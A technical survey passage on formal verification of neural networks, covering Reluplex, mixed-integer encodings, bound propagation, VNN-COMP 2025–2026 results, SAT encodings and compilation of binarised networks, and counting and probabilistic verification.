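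### Splitting only when necessary

Reluplex, the 2017 method of Katz and colleagues, delays deciding whether each ReLU is on or off for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a procedure for solving linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU with one variable for its input and another for its output, and at first ignores the connection between them. It finds values that meet all the linear conditions, then corrects the values for ReLUs whose output is wrong for their input.

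On the small network, let z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x1 + x2 − 1 be the inputs of the two ReLUs. To avoid a strict inequality, suppose the query requires B to lead by at least 0.1. At ε = 0.4, a run could go like this:

| Step | x1, x2 | z1 and h1 | z2 and h2 | ReLUs that don't match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the linear conditions only | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4 and 0 | −0.2 and 0.1 | both |
| Raise x2 until z2 equals h2 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.1 | the first |
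| Lower z1 to 0 and keep z2 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.1 | none |

The last row is a witness, with score A at 0 and score B at 0.1, and the run needed no case splits.

At ε = 0.25 no witness exists, so repairing one ReLU always breaks something else. After a certain number of repairs to the same ReLU, Reluplex splits it into an "on" case and an "off" case. Suppose it splits the second ReLU. In the "off" case, score B is 0, so it can't exceed score A. In the "on" case, score B is x1 + x2 − 1. Score A is at least x1 − x2, because a ReLU's output is never below its input. Score B minus score A is therefore at most 2·x2 − 1, which is at most −0.1 here. These two cases rule out a witness without splitting the first ReLU.

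Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, keeps this approach and also calculates each neuron's possible range. If the range shows that a ReLU is always on or always off, Marabou can replace it with a linear formula instead of splitting it. Version 2.0 handles many other activation functions.

NeuralSAT makes more use of failed cases. It searches over true-or-false choices, one for each ReLU, and checks whether the network allows the combination chosen so far. Suppose that, at ε = 0.25, it switches the first ReLU of the small network off and the second on. The first choice requires x1 ≤ x2, so x1 + x2 is at most 0.9, but the second requires x1 + x2 to be at least 1. NeuralSAT can then record the rule "the first ReLU is on or the second is off". Whenever it later switches the first ReLU off, the rule immediately switches the second off too.

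When a search finds that some ReLUs cannot be in a particular combination of active and inactive states, it can record a rule that excludes this combination from the rest of the search. This technique, called conflict-driven clause learning, comes from programs that solve purely logical formulas. It helps more when the rules are short, because in a network with 300 ReLUs, a rule about two of them excludes a quarter of all combinations, while a rule about 50 excludes only a tiny share.

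### The mixed-integer encoding

A second approach hands the whole query to an optimiser for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU, the tool first finds a lower limit l and an upper limit u on its input z. If l is negative and u is positive, it adds a variable d that can only be 0 or 1, and describes the output h with four inequalities:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·d

h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

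If d = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h to equal z, so the ReLU is on. If d = 0, the first and third force h to equal 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the ReLU is off. A ReLU that cannot switch within the region needs no d.

At ε = 0.25, z1 lies between −0.1 and 0.85, and z2 lies between −0.65 and 0.3. The tool uses the optimiser to find the largest value of h2 − h1, B's lead, within these limits. If that value is 0 or less, the query is unsatisfiable.

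The optimiser first lets each d take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. B's largest lead is then about 0.174, at x1 = x2 = 0.45, with the second ReLU's d at about 0.58. This isn't a witness, because d must be either 0 or 1. The optimiser therefore tries each value for that ReLU separately. B's lead is at most 0 with d = 0 and at most −0.1 with d = 1. The true maximum is 0, a tie, so B never wins.

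Narrow limits on z can greatly shorten the search. If the tool used −10 and 10 for both ReLUs, the encoding would still be correct, but the first linear program would allow a lead of 4.95 instead of 0.174. This hardly matters with two ReLUs, but on a large network such loose limits can leave the optimiser with almost nothing to prune, so it has to try far more combinations. α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks and first calculates tight limits by another method.

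### Bounds first, branches later

The other method is bound propagation. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, calculates the lowest and highest possible values of each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer.

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| x2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.45 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.85 |
| x1 + x2 − 1 | −0.3 to −0.1 | −0.65 to 0.3 |
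| Score A | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.85 |
| Score B | 0 | 0 to 0.3 |
| B minus A | −0.5 to −0.3 | −0.85 to 0.3 |

At ε = 0.05, the interval for B minus A is entirely negative, so a few additions answer the query. At ε = 0.25, its upper bound is 0.3, which leaves the query undecided. Interval arithmetic gets this bound by combining B's highest score with A's lowest, even though they occur at different inputs. B scores 0.3 only at (0.85, 0.45), where A scores 0.4.

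Linear bounds keep some of that connection. Instead of giving a neuron a fixed range, the tool places its output between two linear expressions. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u and can switch, then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.25, the right-hand side gives score B ≤ 0.316·(x1 + x2 − 0.35), and the left-hand side gives score A ≥ α·(x1 − x2). Subtracting these gives a linear upper bound on B minus A, and the highest value of a linear expression over a box is always at a corner. With α = 1, B's lead is at most 0.242. With α = 0.316, the terms with x1 cancel, and the limit falls to 0.174, the same value as in the relaxed linear program.

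The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to optimising these slopes by gradient steps, which here serve to tighten the bound rather than to search for a witness. A poor slope weakens the bound but doesn't make it wrong, so the optimisation can stop at any time without invalidating the proof.

The limit of 0.174 is still above 0, so the tool has to branch. In this method, called branch and bound, it splits a ReLU, calculates new bounds for each branch, drops the branches it can settle and splits the others again. If it splits the second ReLU first, it can settle both branches without splitting again. With the ReLU off, score B is 0 and can't exceed score A. With the ReLU on, score B is x1 + x2 − 1, and choosing α = 1 for the first ReLU gives a limit of 2·x2 − 1, which is at most −0.1.

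If the tool splits the first ReLU instead, the proof has three final branches rather than two. In the "off" branch, x1 ≤ x2, so x2 − x1 is never negative and the tool may add it to any upper bound. Adding it to x1 + x2 − 1 gives 2·x2 − 1, which is at most −0.1, so the second ReLU is also off and the scores tie. The "β" in the verifier's name refers to the multipliers used to add a branch's conditions to the bounds in this way. In the "on" branch, the limit is still 0.174, so the tool has to split the second ReLU too. With hundreds of ReLUs, a poor order can increase the running time from seconds to days, so verifiers put a lot of effort into choosing which ReLU to split next.

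A tool can also cut the input box into smaller boxes instead of splitting a ReLU. At ε = 0.25, interval arithmetic settles the query if the tool cuts x1 into four well-chosen slices, or into seven if it always halves the range. At ε = 0.3, no number of cuts is enough, because the largest true lead is exactly 0 and interval arithmetic gives an upper limit slightly above 0 for every box that touches x2 = 0.5 and reaches past x1 = 0.5. Splitting the second ReLU settles this query immediately. Cutting the input box is most useful when there are few inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, cuts the input region on small problems and splits ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

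The bounds can also show that part of a box is safe. On the small network at ε = 0.25, the bound with α = 0.316 is 0.316·(2·x2 − 0.35), which is at most 0 wherever x2 ≤ 0.175. The tool can discard that strip and search only the rest. In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added a method of this kind, Clip-and-Verify. In a statement included by Kaulen and colleagues, the team says the method cut the problem size and total running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

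Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can work on many branches at once. This is probably the main reason it has overtaken methods that solve a linear program for every branch. Linear programs often give tighter bounds on deep networks, but they take much longer to solve, and bound propagation can examine far more branches in the same time.

Several competitors propagate whole shapes instead of separate bounds. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes, shapes that record how different neurons depend on the same inputs. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which describe a region by linear inequalities. A star set can represent the result of each on-or-off case exactly, but the number of sets keeps growing. NNV starts with a coarse approximation and switches to more precise ones only if that fails.

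### Why the worst case is hard

All these engines can still run out of time, and the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues suggests that no method will avoid this on every query. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but no known method always finds one in a reasonable number of steps. For ReLU networks, a list of which ReLUs are on is easy to check because fixing them leaves only a linear program. The proof also shows that network queries can express any formula of true-or-false variables. A fast method for all networks would therefore also solve a large family of problems for which decades of research have found no fast method.

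The SAT ReLU benchmark, proposed by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, turns such formulas into networks. Each formula is a list of clauses, and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs, y1 and y2. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0.

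A construction with the right number of ReLUs works as follows. For the clause "a or b or not c", one ReLU calculates

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

When every variable is 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let y1 be 1 minus the sum of these values over all clauses, which takes c ReLUs to compute. Then y1 equals 1 only if every clause is true.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so y1 is 1 even if the formula has no solution. The other 2v ReLUs are used to exclude such inputs. For each variable a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between. The sum of these expressions, y2, is therefore at most 0 only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1.

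The benchmark contains 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and two other tools answered all 100 correctly. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, found all 50 solutions but proved only one of the other 50 formulas unsatisfiable. Formulas of this size can evidently be manageable for an exhaustive search. NP-completeness means only that some queries of each size may take a very long time, which better engineering cannot entirely prevent.

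A network can also be harder to verify than another network that computes the same function. The benchmark ReluSplitter rewrites the networks in old queries so that ReLUs that were always on or always off can switch. For example, ReLU(z − 0.4) − ReLU(0.4 − z) + 0.4 equals z for every z. If z lies between 0.3 and 0.5, ReLU(z) never switches, but both ReLUs in the longer expression do. The number of ReLUs that can switch within the region is therefore a better guide to difficulty than the total number.

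### Results of the competition

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, which had 24 benchmarks on the regular track and six on the extended track. Each benchmark was worth up to 100 points, so the maximum on the regular track was 2,400. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344.0, followed by Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Vibecheck is a newcomer that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Vibecheck combines most of the methods described above, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and slope optimisation.

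In 2025, seven tools were ranked on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first again, with 1,566.9 of 1,600 points. NeuralSAT scored 1,430.2 and PyRAT scored 1,228.4. The smallest networks had at most a few hundred parameters, and the largest had 138 million.

The table shows how many properties the winner proved, how many it found to be violated, and how many queries it left unanswered on each regular benchmark of 2026. Most of the unanswered queries timed out, but the scoring treats a crash or an "unknown" the same way.

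| Benchmark | Subject | Parameters | 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 / 47 / 0 | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| Cersyve | safety of controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 / 6 / 0 | 6 / 6 / 0 |
| cGAN | generated road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 8 / 12 / 1 | 9 / 12 / 0 |
| Challenging Certified Training | photographs | not listed | 27 / 11 / 22 | not included |
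| CIFAR-100 | photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 / 33 / 40 | 100 / 29 / 71 |
| Collins RUL | life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 / 17 / 0 | 39 / 23 / 0 |
| CORA | digits and small photographs | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 25 / 127 / 28 | 22 / 131 / 27 |
| Dist Shift | distorted digits | 342,000 to 855,000 | 64 / 8 / 0 | 65 / 7 / 0 |
| LinearizeNN | taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 59 / 1 / 0 | 59 / 1 / 0 |
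| LSNC-ReLU | stability of a drone | 275 | 68 / 12 / 0 | 68 / 12 / 0 |
| MalBeWare | malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 121 / 29 / 0 | 131 / 19 / 0 |
| MetaRoom | camera movements indoors | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 93 / 6 / 1 | 94 / 5 / 1 |
| ml4acopf | power grids | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 / 6 / 1 | 58 / 5 / 6 |
| NN4Sys | databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 / 0 / 0 | 194 / 0 / 0 |
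| ReluSplitter | rewritten networks | 13,000 to 625,000 | 96 / 24 / 0 | 151 / 20 / 49 |
| safeNLP | sentences | 4,000 | 418 / 662 / 0 | 433 / 647 / 0 |
| SAT ReLU | Boolean formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| SoundnessBench | hidden counterexamples | 1.7 million | 14 / 45 / 0, one wrong | 0 / 50 / 0 |
| TinyImageNet | photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 / 38 / 23 | 137 / 38 / 25 |
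| TLLVerifyBench | randomly generated networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 20 / 12 / 0 | 15 / 17 / 0 |
| Traffic signs | networks with binary weights | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 0 / 36 / 9 | 0 / 43 / 2 |
| VGGNet-16 | large photographs | 138 million | 18 / 0 / 0 | 17 / 1 / 0 |
| ViT | small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 / 0 / 77 | 125 / 0 / 75 |
| YOLO | object detection | not listed | 66 / 0 / 6 | 61 / 0 / 11 |

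Many benchmarks use different queries each year, so small changes between the columns are weak evidence of progress. The improvement on CIFAR-100, from 71 unanswered queries to 40, is large enough to suggest a real advance. The results on ReluSplitter also look much better, but its 2026 version had only 120 queries instead of 220.

α,β-CROWN also answered all 245 queries on the extended track in 2026. These included 50 that appear to compare ACAS Xu networks with the same structure, using the features for several networks in VNN-LIB 2.0. The winner proved 46 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other four. PyRAT answered 40 and Vibecheck 38. In another 50 queries, on whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, the winner found a counterexample every time.

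Some lower-placed tools have strengths that the overall ranking doesn't show. nnenum came eleventh but answered every query in the Collins RUL and LinearizeNN benchmarks without a graphics processor. It also settled many ACAS Xu queries in less than half a second, while the winner often needed more than a second. Someone with a small ReLU network could reasonably try several tools instead of just the winner.

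### Which networks and radii are within reach

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. TLLVerifyBench has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and seven of the tools answered at least 31 of the 32 queries. The ViT networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but the winner left 77 of 200 queries unanswered. These networks have 3,072 inputs and contain functions such as softmax, which don't divide neatly into "on" and "off" cases.

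VGGNet-16 has 138 million parameters, which makes the field look more advanced than it is. Some of its queries allow changes to a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The competition included only 18 of these queries, and the full set is weak evidence about a typical query for a network of this size.

Solvers can search large regions exhaustively when the network is small and has few inputs. The 12 Cersyve queries, which have two to six inputs, cover the whole range of states that a controller may encounter, and α,β-CROWN answered all of them. ACAS Xu was at the limit of what was feasible in 2017 but is now routine. Katz and colleagues' proofs of property 3 took about eleven minutes each on average. In 2026, α,β-CROWN answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds each, and most of its proofs took less than three seconds. Better hardware accounts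 for part of the speedup.

With photographs, the radius has to be small, and the network usually has to be trained in a way that makes proofs easier. The CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255 from the first section comes from Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark of networks trained this way. In the same benchmark, another CIFAR-10 network was tested at a radius of 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness scale. It labelled 57.19% of the original images correctly. The verifier proved 35.49% of all images safe and timed out on only 1.34%. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes and larger images, the radius was 1/255. The network labelled 41.21% of the original images correctly, and the verifier proved 27.81% of all images safe and timed out on 2.36%.

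On CIFAR-10, 6.58% of images timed out at a radius of 2/255, compared with 1.34% at 8/255. The networks differ between the two radii, and training for a larger radius probably leaves fewer ReLUs that can switch, while reducing accuracy. A version of the 2/255 network with wider layers was slightly more accurate, at 85.37%, but the verifier proved fewer images safe (60.28%) and more than twice as many timed out. A developer who wants a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate network.

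The benchmarks can make verifiers look worse than they are, because proposers often remove easy queries. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that a basic bound calculation can settle, and ViT also leaves out images for which a strong attack finds a counterexample. But some radii are so small that a proof has little practical value. MetaRoom's examples include camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees.

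In the traffic sign benchmark, no tool proved any property in either year. Its networks use a function that outputs only −1 or 1, and the radius ranges from 1 to 15 brightness levels. The 36 counterexamples found in 2026 show that most of these properties are false, but the remaining nine could be false, or true but too hard for the tools to prove.

### Why tools try a falsifier first

Bounds can never close a branch that contains a witness. On the small network at ε = 0.4, B leads by 0.2 at (0.8, 0.6), so every correct upper bound on its lead in a region containing that point is at least 0.2. The tool will keep splitting the region until it tests a witness or solves a case exactly. A gradient search might find one in a few steps, which is why many verifiers look for a witness before they attempt a proof.

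A failed attempt usually wastes little time. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN found most counterexamples in about a third of a second, while one of the harder proofs took 12.9 seconds. A tool could also run both searches at the same time, as Agate does.

On safeNLP, SuperSimple found counterexamples to 662 properties using only projected gradient descent, as many as the winner found. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple matched the winner's 33 counterexamples but proved no properties, because its only proof method was the basic kind that the proposers had used to remove easy images. The computationally intensive part of a verifier therefore contributes mainly to the proofs.

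SoundnessBench is an exception because its counterexamples were deliberately hidden where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. In 2026, SuperSimple found none of them, PyRAT found 7, NeuralSAT 13, Vibecheck 39 and α,β-CROWN 45.

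## Networks with true-or-false inputs

If every input value is either true or false, a network has finitely many possible inputs, but only the smallest networks have few enough to check one by one. A black-and-white image of 10×10 pixels already allows 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. Propositional logic, which has only "and", "or" and "not", can describe some of these networks exactly. Mature tools for such formulas can then search for a witness or count how many inputs near a reference input the network gets wrong.

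### A neuron that takes a vote

In a binarised network, nearly all weights and activations are +1 or −1. Each neuron reverses the sign of the inputs with weight −1, adds up all its inputs, and outputs +1 if the total reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise. These networks use little memory and run fast, so they suit phones and embedded devices.

The thresholds usually involve real numbers, because training also learns how to shift and rescale each total. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, show how these numbers disappear from the formula. Their example is a neuron with three inputs that outputs +1 if

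0.8·(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0

This simplifies to x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ −0.87. Three inputs of ±1 can only add up to −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the condition holds exactly when at least two of them are +1. The neuron takes a majority vote. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its output is:

(x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3) or (x2 and x3)

This formula is exact, even though the neuron's parameters were decimals. The natural distance between two true-or-false inputs is the number of bits that differ. The table shows the reference input 110 and every input that differs from it by one bit.

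| Input | Inputs that are true | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 3 | 1 |

Two of the three possible flips change the output.

### From thresholds to clauses

A SAT solver looks for values that make a formula of true-or-false variables true, or proves that there are none. It normally expects a list of clauses, like the formulas behind the SAT ReLU benchmark. If y is the output of the majority neuron, six clauses describe it:

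- not x1 or not x2 or y
- not x1 or not x3 or y
- not x2 or not x3 or y
- x1 or x2 or not y
- x1 or x3 or not y
- x2 or x3 or not y

A majority vote over the inputs x1, x2 and x3 can be written as three clauses that make the output y true if two inputs are true, and three that make it false if two inputs are false. To check whether changing at most one bit of the input 110 can make y false, the query adds the clause "not y" and a limit on the changes. This limit is also a majority vote, since it requires at least two of "x1", "x2" and "not x3" to hold. The solver can return 010 or 100.

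Listing every combination in this way fails for larger neurons. A neuron that needs 50 true inputs out of 100 would require about 10²⁹ clauses just to say when it switches on. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, use a sequential counter instead. It adds a variable r(i, j), which is true if at least j of the first i inputs are true, and connects these variables with the rule

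r(i, j) = r(i−1, j) or (input i and r(i−1, j−1))

In words, at least j of the first i inputs are true if at least j of the first i−1 are true, or if at least j−1 of those are true and input i is also true. An input with weight −1 is negated before it enters the counter. For the input 110, r(2, 2) is true, so r(3, 2), the neuron's output, is also true. The neuron with 100 inputs now needs about 5,000 extra variables and 20,000 clauses, which a solver can handle easily.

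The same counter can express a query about many images at once. For example, a user can ask whether a single change would fool the network on at least half of a set of images. The user makes one copy of the network's clauses per image, gives each copy a variable that is true if the network mislabels that image, and uses the counter to require that at least half of these variables are true.

Narodytska and colleagues tested networks with 500 neurons in four layers on three sets of handwritten digits. They used 200 correctly labelled images from each set and gave the solver 300 seconds per image. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. The table gives the number of images for which each method found a counterexample or proved that none exists, with the average time for those images.

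| Images | Radius (brightness levels) | SAT solver | SAT solver, guided | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 1 | 180 (77 s) | 171 (34 s) | 130 (32 s) |
| Plain digits | 5 | 191 (80 s) | 188 (36 s) | 165 (29 s) |
| Rotated digits | 1 | 179 (57 s) | 197 (14 s) | 125 (11 s) |
| Rotated digits | 5 | 196 (63 s) | 198 (14 s) | 170 (11 s) |
| Digits on a picture background | 1 | 191 (18 s) | 191 (13 s) | 143 (41 s) |
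| Digits on a picture background | 5 | 104 (49 s) | 116 (47 s) | 70 (54 s) |

The guided method splits the network after its first layer. It finds a possible output of that layer and checks whether the remaining layers could turn it into a wrong label. If they can't, the method works out which values in the output prevent a wrong label and excludes every other output that shares them. On the first two sets, integer programming solved far fewer images, and its low average times leave out the ones it failed on.

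The SAT solver proved that 138 of the 200 images with a picture background have no counterexample at radius 1, but it could prove this for only 3 at radius 5. Even these small changes are easier to search than they would be in an ordinary network, because this network first turns every grey pixel black or white. A change of one brightness level therefore matters only for pixels right next to the threshold.

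### Compiling the network once

A SAT solver has to start a new search for every query. The alternative is to translate the network once into a form in which many queries are easy. For a single neuron, this can be a decision diagram, which reads the inputs in a fixed order and merges any branches that need the same information from then on. The diagram for the majority neuron has four decision points:

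- Read x1 and go to the matching copy of the x2 step.
- If x1 was 1, read x2. If x2 is 1, output 1. Otherwise go to x3.
- If x1 was 0, read x2. If x2 is 0, output 0. Otherwise go to x3.
- Output x3.

To find the fewest flips that change the output for 110, a program works upwards from the end of the diagram. At each point, it counts the flips needed if the bit is kept and if it is flipped, including that flip, and takes the smaller number. At the x3 step, keeping x3 = 0 gives output 0, so no flips are needed. At the x2 step, one flip is needed if x1 is 1, because keeping x2 = 1 would fix the output at 1. No flips are needed if x1 is 0. At the top, keeping x1 requires one flip later, and flipping x1 requires no more flips, so the answer is 1. The program visits each point once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the diagram.

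Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) compile whole networks in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*. They compile each neuron, connect the results and turn them into a sentential decision diagram, a more compact kind of circuit. Their networks have true-or-false inputs and activations, but the weights can be any real numbers.

The circuit has to obey two rules, which *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) also explains. Under decomposability, the parts joined by an "and" share no variables, so a program can check each part separately for satisfiability. Under determinism, at most one part of an "or" can be true at a time, so the program can count the satisfying inputs of each part and add them up. The majority formula breaks the rule of determinism. Each of its three parts is true for two inputs, which adds up to 6, but the correct count is 4 because 111 appears in all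 three. This version obeys both rules:

(x1 and x2) or (x1 and not x2 and x3) or (not x1 and x2 and x3)

Its parts are true for 2, 1 and 1 inputs, which gives 4.

Shi and colleagues compiled small convolutional networks that distinguish two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16×16 pixels. They compiled one network, which told 0 from 1 with a test accuracy of 98.74%, into a circuit with 5,900 nodes that covers all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. Using the circuit, they found that three white pixels in one image of a 0 guaranteed that label, whatever the other 253 pixels were. They then set those other pixels to make the image look like a 1, and the network still labelled it 0.

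They also compared two networks for telling 1 from 2, which differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Circuit nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average flips needed to change the label, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average flips needed, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Most flips needed for any image | 27 | 13 |

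The test accuracies are close, but one network is much easier to fool. The average over all possible images makes the difference look larger than it is in practice, since nearly all of those images are random patterns of pixels. On the test images, which are a better guide, the gap is less than two flips.

Compilation is useful for answering many queries about a network that will not change, since a retrained network must be compiled again. It is also useful for computing a count or an average that a single search can't provide. For one query about one image, a SAT solver is usually the better choice. The main obstacle to compilation is the size of the diagram, which in the worst case has on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes for a single neuron with n inputs and arbitrary weights. If the weights are whole numbers, the size is at most proportional to n times the sum of their absolute values and the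 threshold. Shi and colleagues therefore tried rounding the weights of single neurons with 256 inputs. With two digits of precision, a neuron that separates 0 from 1 kept an accuracy of 98.6%. With five digits, the compiler ran out of memory on all ten neurons they tried.

A network's circuit can be large even when the diagram for each neuron is small, because combining the diagrams can multiply their sizes. The compiled digit networks have only about 60 neurons each, compared with the 500 in the networks that Narodytska and colleagues gave to a SAT solver.

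### Counting the wrong answers

A million wrongly labelled inputs near a reference input may matter more than one, so it can be useful to count them. Counting them exactly is at least as hard as finding one, and probably much harder. Baluta and colleagues therefore approximate the count, with a guarantee on its accuracy. The user chooses an error tolerance and a failure probability, which were 0.8 and 0.2 in most of their experiments. With those settings, the reported count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80%. If the true count is 1,000, the tool will usually report between 556 and 1,800.

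Their tool, NPAQ, writes the network as clauses and passes them to an approximate counter. The counter splits the inputs at random into buckets of roughly equal size, has a SAT solver list every witness in one bucket, and multiplies the number of witnesses by the number of buckets. On the majority neuron, for example, it could split the eight inputs by whether x1 equals x2. The half where they are equal contains two inputs with output 1 (110 and 111), so the estimate is 4, the correct count. If it instead split the inputs by whether the number of true inputs is even, one half would contain three inputs with output 1 and the other half would contain one, so the estimate would be 6 or 2, depending on the half chosen. Practical counters use larger buckets and take the median of several runs to make such errors unlikely.

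Counting requires a more careful encoding than an ordinary search does. The encoding adds variables of its own, and if one of these can be either true or false for the same input, the counter will count that input twice. Baluta and colleagues prove that their encoding admits exactly the right inputs, and they count each setting of the input variables only once.

The tests of NPAQ covered 84 networks with up to 51,410 parameters. NPAQ answered 1,025 of 1,056 queries within 24 hours each. The robustness queries used 30 images per network, each showing a digit reduced to 10×10 black-and-white pixels.

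| Neurons per layer | Test accuracy | Wrong labels within 2 flips | Wrong labels at exactly 5 flips | Timeouts at 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.10% | 22.27% | 0 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.63% | 27.91% | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.25% | 24.04% | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.15% | 38.70% | 17 |

The most accurate network has the largest share of wrong labels at five flips, but that figure covers only the 13 images on which the counter finished.

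These queries could be answered without a counter. There are 75,287,520 ways to flip five pixels out of 100, and an ordinary computer could run all of those images through such a small network in minutes. Random sampling would also work well, since 10,000 images are enough to estimate a share of 22% to within about one percentage point.

The guarantee is also too loose to support one of the paper's comparisons. Baluta and colleagues retrained the networks on altered images, which should make them more robust, and found that the original network had fewer wrongly labelled neighbours in 11 of 16 cases. But each count may be wrong by a factor of 1.8, so two counts have to differ by a factor of more than 3.2 to be sure under the guarantee which is larger, and none of the 16 pairs do. The actual errors are probably smaller. In a test with three other queries, tightening the tolerance from 0.8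 to 0.1 changed the counts by no more than about 10%, though it took roughly 16 times as long.

Counting is more useful when the inputs are too numerous to list and the witnesses are rare. If one input in a trillion is a witness, sampling needs trillions of attempts, while NPAQ's running time didn't depend much on how common the witnesses were. Two other sets of queries had up to 2⁶⁶ and 2⁹⁶ possible inputs. The second set concerned trojan attacks, in which an attacker trains a network to give a chosen label to any image that contains a certain pattern. In one such network, the attack's success rate on test images rose from 50.75% to 68.47% during training, while its success rate on all possible images with the pattern fell from 39.06% to 5.76%. An attacker who uses realistic images would care about the success rate on test images. The count weights every image equally, and Baluta and colleagues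 leave weighting by likelihood to future work.

### The probability of a violation

Real-valued inputs can't be counted, but a tool can measure what share of a region violates a property, or the probability of a violation under a given input distribution. For the small network at ε = 0.4, with every point in the box equally likely, this is the probability that B beats A. A tool can cut the box into pieces and keep one total for the pieces it has proved safe and another for those it has proved contain only violations.

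| Cut | Proved safe | Proved to violate | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% | 0% to 100% |
| at x2 = 0.5 | 83.3% | 0% | 0% to 16.7% |
| upper piece at x1 = 0.5 | 83.3% | 10.4% | 10.4% to 16.7% |
| its left part at x1 = 0.4 | 87.5% | 10.4% | 10.4% to 12.5% |

The exact probability is about 11.5%. Unlike the limits from sampling, these limits are certain, and further cuts can bring them as close together as the user likes. However, the tool can't stop at the first witness and must continue until the undecided part is small.

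Recent methods differ mainly in how they choose the pieces. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits neurons, as many verifiers do for ordinary queries, instead of the input box. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues sample points near the border between safe and unsafe inputs, fit a regression tree to them and use its branches as cuts. They refine the most probable pieces first. They report an obvious advantage over earlier methods, and the result is still a guaranteed range.

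*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) presents RF-ProVe, a method that gives a simpler description of the inputs that lead to a given output, but with a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability. RF-ProVe builds a collection of decision trees from random samples. An earlier method used a single tree, which often split the region of inputs into so many boxes that it could run out of memory.

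A tool with a probabilistic guarantee can give a wrong answer to an ordinary query, because a property can hold for 99.9% of a region and still have a counterexample. In the 2025 competition, NNV included a method based on conformal prediction, which uses a sample of outputs to calculate a range that a new output will fall into with a stated probability. NNV reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties hold, presumably with this method, while α,β-CROWN proved only 100. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed for tiny rounding differences in counterexamples, 19 of NNV's answers turned out to be wrong.

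### What binarising costs

The competition's traffic sign benchmark gives some idea of how accurate binarised networks are. Its proposers, Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timisoara, trained three networks on photographs of German road signs in 43 classes. They also tested two of the networks on Belgian and Chinese signs from the same classes.

| Image size | Binary parameters | Real-valued parameters | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
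|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 1,772,896 | 2,368 | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48×48 | 904,288 | 832 | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
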